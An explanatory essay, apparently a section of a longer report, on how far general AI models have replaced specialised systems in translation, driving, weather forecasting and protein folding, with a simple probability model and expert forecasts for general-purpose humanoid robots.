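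General models overtook the specialists on some tasks before others. In OpenAI's own 2020 tests, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions on one trivia benchmark, compared with 68.0% for a specialised system that could look things up. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 got 29.9% right and the specialised system got 44.5%. In 2022, Tanya Goyal and colleagues found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models trained specifically to summarise.

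Translation took longer. The 2023 report from WMT, the field's main annual contest, had the subtitle "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". A year later, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the era of large language models had arrived but translation was "not solved yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the best system overall and beat the others in 14 language pairs. Those results came from professional annotators, whereas automatic scoring had put a different system first in almost every language pair.

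Companies still build specialised translation models, but they now start from general ones. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a model that learned to follow all kinds of instructions before training mainly on translation.

Parsing is an exception. *AfriSUD* (2026) finds that parsers trained on treebanks still beat general models on nine African languages, and *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) reports a similar advantage over Gemini on Arabic dialects. But modern language systems often do well without explicit analysis of grammar, as *DPH Parser* (2026) notes, so a translation program no longer needs a parser. General models made parsing unnecessary for many purposes before they became good at it. Something similar has begun in robotics. Dex-Net 2.0 calculated where to grip an object as a separate step, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA)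 moves the fingers without that step.

The tasks could merge because they all use text. A language model learns to predict each word $w_i$ from the words before it, which gives a whole text the probability

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A model can learn both translation and summarisation by training to predict the next words in a text. The likeliest words after "The French for cheese is" are a translation, and the likeliest words after an article followed by "In short" are a summary. The web supplied the examples for both tasks. Physical Intelligence cites this as a precedent for robots, and the precedent is real, but robots have no common format as convenient as text.

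### Driving

A self-driving car, like a robot, has to see, decide and move. Engineers used to divide this work among three modules. Perception located other road users, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose a path. Each module passed on only the information its designers had thought to include.

#### Tesla

In 2024, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for all driving, according to Fortune (2025). In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single network that takes in camera video, maps, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. He roughly estimated that it has to reduce two billion input tokens to two output tokens.

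Elluswamy's main argument against modules is that driving involves many small value judgements that nobody can write down. For example, a car may have to choose between driving through a giant puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane would be wrong when the road ahead is clear.

Tesla has kept some parts separate. Each car has two chips that run copies of the network and check each other. The network can output the vehicles, traffic lights and road edges it detects, so engineers can trace a bad decision. A second large network simulates the world for testing, and Tesla uses the same approach for its humanoid, Optimus.

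#### Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and gradually replaced them with fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected components. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower one, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The third uses both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. Training uses errors in the final output to adjust all three.

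Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so an end-to-end system can still have modules. By that definition, both Waymo and Tesla have merged perception, prediction and planning.

Waymo keeps more of its driving system in separate parts than Tesla does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls for lidar and radar as well as cameras, detailed maps made in advance, and an independent validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an interest in saying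 so, since strict standards favour the company with the longest record. Tesla already runs taxis with no employee inside in three cities, but most of the mileage behind Elluswamy's safety claims comes from cars with a person at the wheel.

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, five years before it published the design of a jointly trained model. A machine can therefore be useful before its separate parts are merged.

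### Weather

Forecasters used to need two kinds of model for a single hurricane. Coarse global models were best at predicting its path, which depends on global air currents, but predicting its strength took detailed local models, because strength depends on processes near the core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) presents one model that predicts both, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

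Google DeepMind's model specialises in weather generally, not only hurricanes. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, told AFP that it is the company's everyday weather model pushed to its limits (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

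No general model has replaced the specialised systems for weather forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches them at numerical weather prediction. *Zephyrus* (2025) gave language models weather data and tools for analysing it. The models could answer simple questions about the data but failed completely at global forecasts spanning three months.

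One reason is that the output is a large grid of numbers. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so a map at WeatherNext's resolution, with squares 28 kilometres wide, has about 650,000 numbers for each quantity it shows. GPT-6 Astra took 40 seconds to produce 1,625 numbers in Galbot's walking test. At that rate, one map of one quantity would take more than four hours, while WeatherNext makes a complete 15-day forecast in under a minute. Forecasters want 1,000 such forecasts for each storm.

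A general model would gain little at weather forecasting from most of the text it was trained on, because a text about hurricanes doesn't give the wind speed in every grid square. It doesn't need to replace a specialised weather model if it can run that model as a tool and explain the result.

Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told AFP that human specialists there decide which forecasting models to trust and how to blend them, because a single model's predictions can change wildly from one run to the next.

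### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and biologists want to know the shape into which it folds. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, made this a routine calculation for many proteins after 2020. A common measure of accuracy is the TM-score:

$$\text{TM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}$$

Here $L$ is the number of residues, $d_i$ is how far residue $i$ is from its true position, and $d_0$ is a tolerance that depends on the protein's length. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a residue that is off by $d_0$ contributes half of its maximum to the score.

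Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the positions in a protein's structure without any tools. The models' average scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, barely better than the score of about 0.14 for a random chain. The researchers then trained a general model to fold proteins, adding specialised networks to encode the protein and generate the final structure. It scored 0.808 on 334 proteins, while the best specialist, helped by comparisons with related proteins, scored 0.938. The training also lowered the general model's accuracy on 350 exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

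In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) had more success by freezing a chat model's original parameters and training about 700 million new ones. Their model scored 0.840 on the same benchmark, slightly ahead of a dedicated folding model with a similar number of trained parameters (0.832). Learning to fold proteins also helped it predict what they do. It scored 0.683 out of 1 on that task, compared with 0.638 for a matched model that skipped the folding stage.

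This is the kind of transfer from one skill to another that supporters of a general robot model hope for. But RumiFold also relies on a specialised protein encoder, and the best folding models still perform much better. Six years after AlphaFold 2, protein folding has only begun to merge with general AI.

### Why some fields merged

The table compares four conditions that help to explain the differences: how far the tasks share a data format, how much learning one task helps with another, how fast the system has to respond, and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

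| | Data format | Shared structure | Speed needed | Cost of an error | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Text throughout | Strong | Seconds are fine | Usually low | General models do most of them |
| Parts of driving | Video, motion and steering, recorded together | Strong | A fraction of a second | Possibly fatal | Trained together, with some separate checks |
| Weather and general AI | Grids of numbers against text | Weak | Minutes, for 1,000 forecasts | High, but people check | Specialists lead |
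| Protein folding and general AI | Coordinates against text | Some | Hours are often fine | Low until someone relies on it | Specialists lead, first signs of merging |

Driving merged even though it has the tightest time limit and the most dangerous errors, while protein folding, which has neither problem, has hardly merged at all. This suggests that format and shared structure largely determine whether fields merge, and that time limits and the danger of errors determine which parts engineers keep separate afterwards. Four cases can't establish a rule, though. Money may matter as much, since companies have spent far more on chatbots and cars than on teaching chatbots to fold proteins.

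Vision and grasping already share a data format in vision-language-action models (VLAs). Balance controllers usually receive no images, but a humanoid can record data from its cameras, hands and legs at the same time, much as a car records its cameras and controls. Figure's Helix 02 already uses camera, hand and leg data in one network. Combining data from different robots is harder, because a gripper and a five-fingered hand have different numbers of joints, whereas all Teslas share the same basic controls, steering and acceleration.

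Grasping has a lot in common with vision and something in common with navigation, but nobody has measured a clear benefit from combining it with leg control. For a robot on an empty floor, grasping and leg control may have very little in common.

A robot can use a slow model to recognise a mug, but it needs a fast one to keep its balance. Waymo had a similar problem and solved it by running a fast component beside a slow one and training them together. Engineers could likewise keep a humanoid's balance controller as a separate network but train it with the rest of the system.

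Walking is the skill most likely to keep an independent safety check like Waymo's, because a falling humanoid can injure someone, while a bad grip can break a glass and mistaking one sock for another does little harm. That check will be harder to build than Waymo's because a humanoid can't simply brake to a stop.

Judged by these conditions, vision and grasping should merge first, and they have largely done so inside robots. Navigation should follow, and balance should come last, perhaps as a separate part of a jointly trained system.

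The precedents are less useful for predicting when the robotics fields might merge. A general model won the translation contest eight years after the transformer appeared, and Waymo described its jointly trained system 16 years after the project began. Adding those intervals to 2023, when the first VLA appeared, gives 2031 and 2039. But the starting point is arbitrary, and counting from 1973, when WABOT-1 was completed, would have put both dates in the 1980s.

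### A simple model of "later" and "less likely"

Suppose $p$ is the chance that anyone ever builds an integrated system, and $d$ is the number of years by which specialisation delays it. The chance that the system exists by year $t$ is

$$F(t) = p \times G(t-d)$$

where $G$ describes the timing if the system is ever going to exist. People who think specialisation makes the system come later expect a larger $d$, and people who think it makes the system less likely expect a smaller $p$.

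Let $G(t) = 1 - e^{-0.1t}$ once the clock starts, and zero before then. This gives a system that will eventually arrive roughly a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already. All the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for real robots.

| | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 15 | By year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect ($p = 0.9$, no delay) | 35% | 57% | 70% | 88% |
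| Later ($p = 0.9$, five-year delay) | 0% | 35% | 57% | 87% |
| Less likely ($p = 0.6$, no delay) | 24% | 38% | 47% | 59% |

The two claims give almost the same forecast at year 10. By year 40, the delay makes almost no difference, but the lower chance of success still changes the forecast by nearly 30 percentage points.

Waiting to see what happens doesn't separate them quickly either. Imagine someone who initially thinks the two claims equally plausible and then sees no integrated system by year $t$. The probability this person should give to "less likely" is

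$$\frac{1-F_{\text{less}}(t)}{\big(1-F_{\text{less}}(t)\big)+\big(1-F_{\text{later}}(t)\big)}$$

That comes to 49% after 10 years, 55% after 15 and 76% after 40. After a decade without success, this person would be about as undecided as before, and even after four decades they would still be unsure.

A longer delay makes early forecasts even more misleading. With $p = 0.9$ and a delay of 15 years, the chance of a merger is zero by year 15 but 83% by year 40.

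Evidence about causes can change $p$ sooner. If skills interfered badly in every shared network, and separately built parts also failed to work together, $p$ should fall long before year 40. Driving looks like a case of delay, since its problems took many years to overcome but driverless taxis did arrive. Weather forecasting and protein folding fit either claim, because a field that hasn't merged with general AI by 2026 may still do so later.

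### Current forecasts

Published forecasts for general-purpose robots differ partly because they describe different achievements:

| Who and when | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, March 2025 | A solution to the problem of general-purpose humanoids | Within a few years |
| Ken Goldberg, August 2025 | General-purpose robots in common use | One day, but not within ten years |
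| Rodney Brooks, September 2025 | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away |
| Rodney Brooks, July 2026 | Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030 at the earliest, and he hopes by 2040 |

Huang's forecast is about solving a technical problem, and Goldberg's is about widespread use. Both could be right if deployment took another decade. Brooks's forecasts cover hands and profits, so they could come true without a robot that does everything. Only Goldberg addresses both numbers in the model. He expects a high $p$ and a long wait but doesn't give a percentage.

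A looser definition can make a forecast almost uninformative. According to the profile published with Elluswamy's talk, he predicted that humanoids will be able to interact in natural language by 2035, but Google DeepMind's system for humanoids already talks to people.

The largest survey with percentages covers AI in general and dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the researchers were asked about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, and the 69-year gap shows how strongly a forecast can depend on the wording of the question.

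Experts have also both underestimated and overestimated earlier mergers. McCoy told Quanta Magazine that his research team considered working on transformers in the summer of 2017 and dismissed them as "a flash in the pan". In driving, Elon Musk promised in October 2016 that a Tesla would cross the United States by itself before the end of 2017. Tesla's taxis were running in Austin without a safety driver by early 2026.
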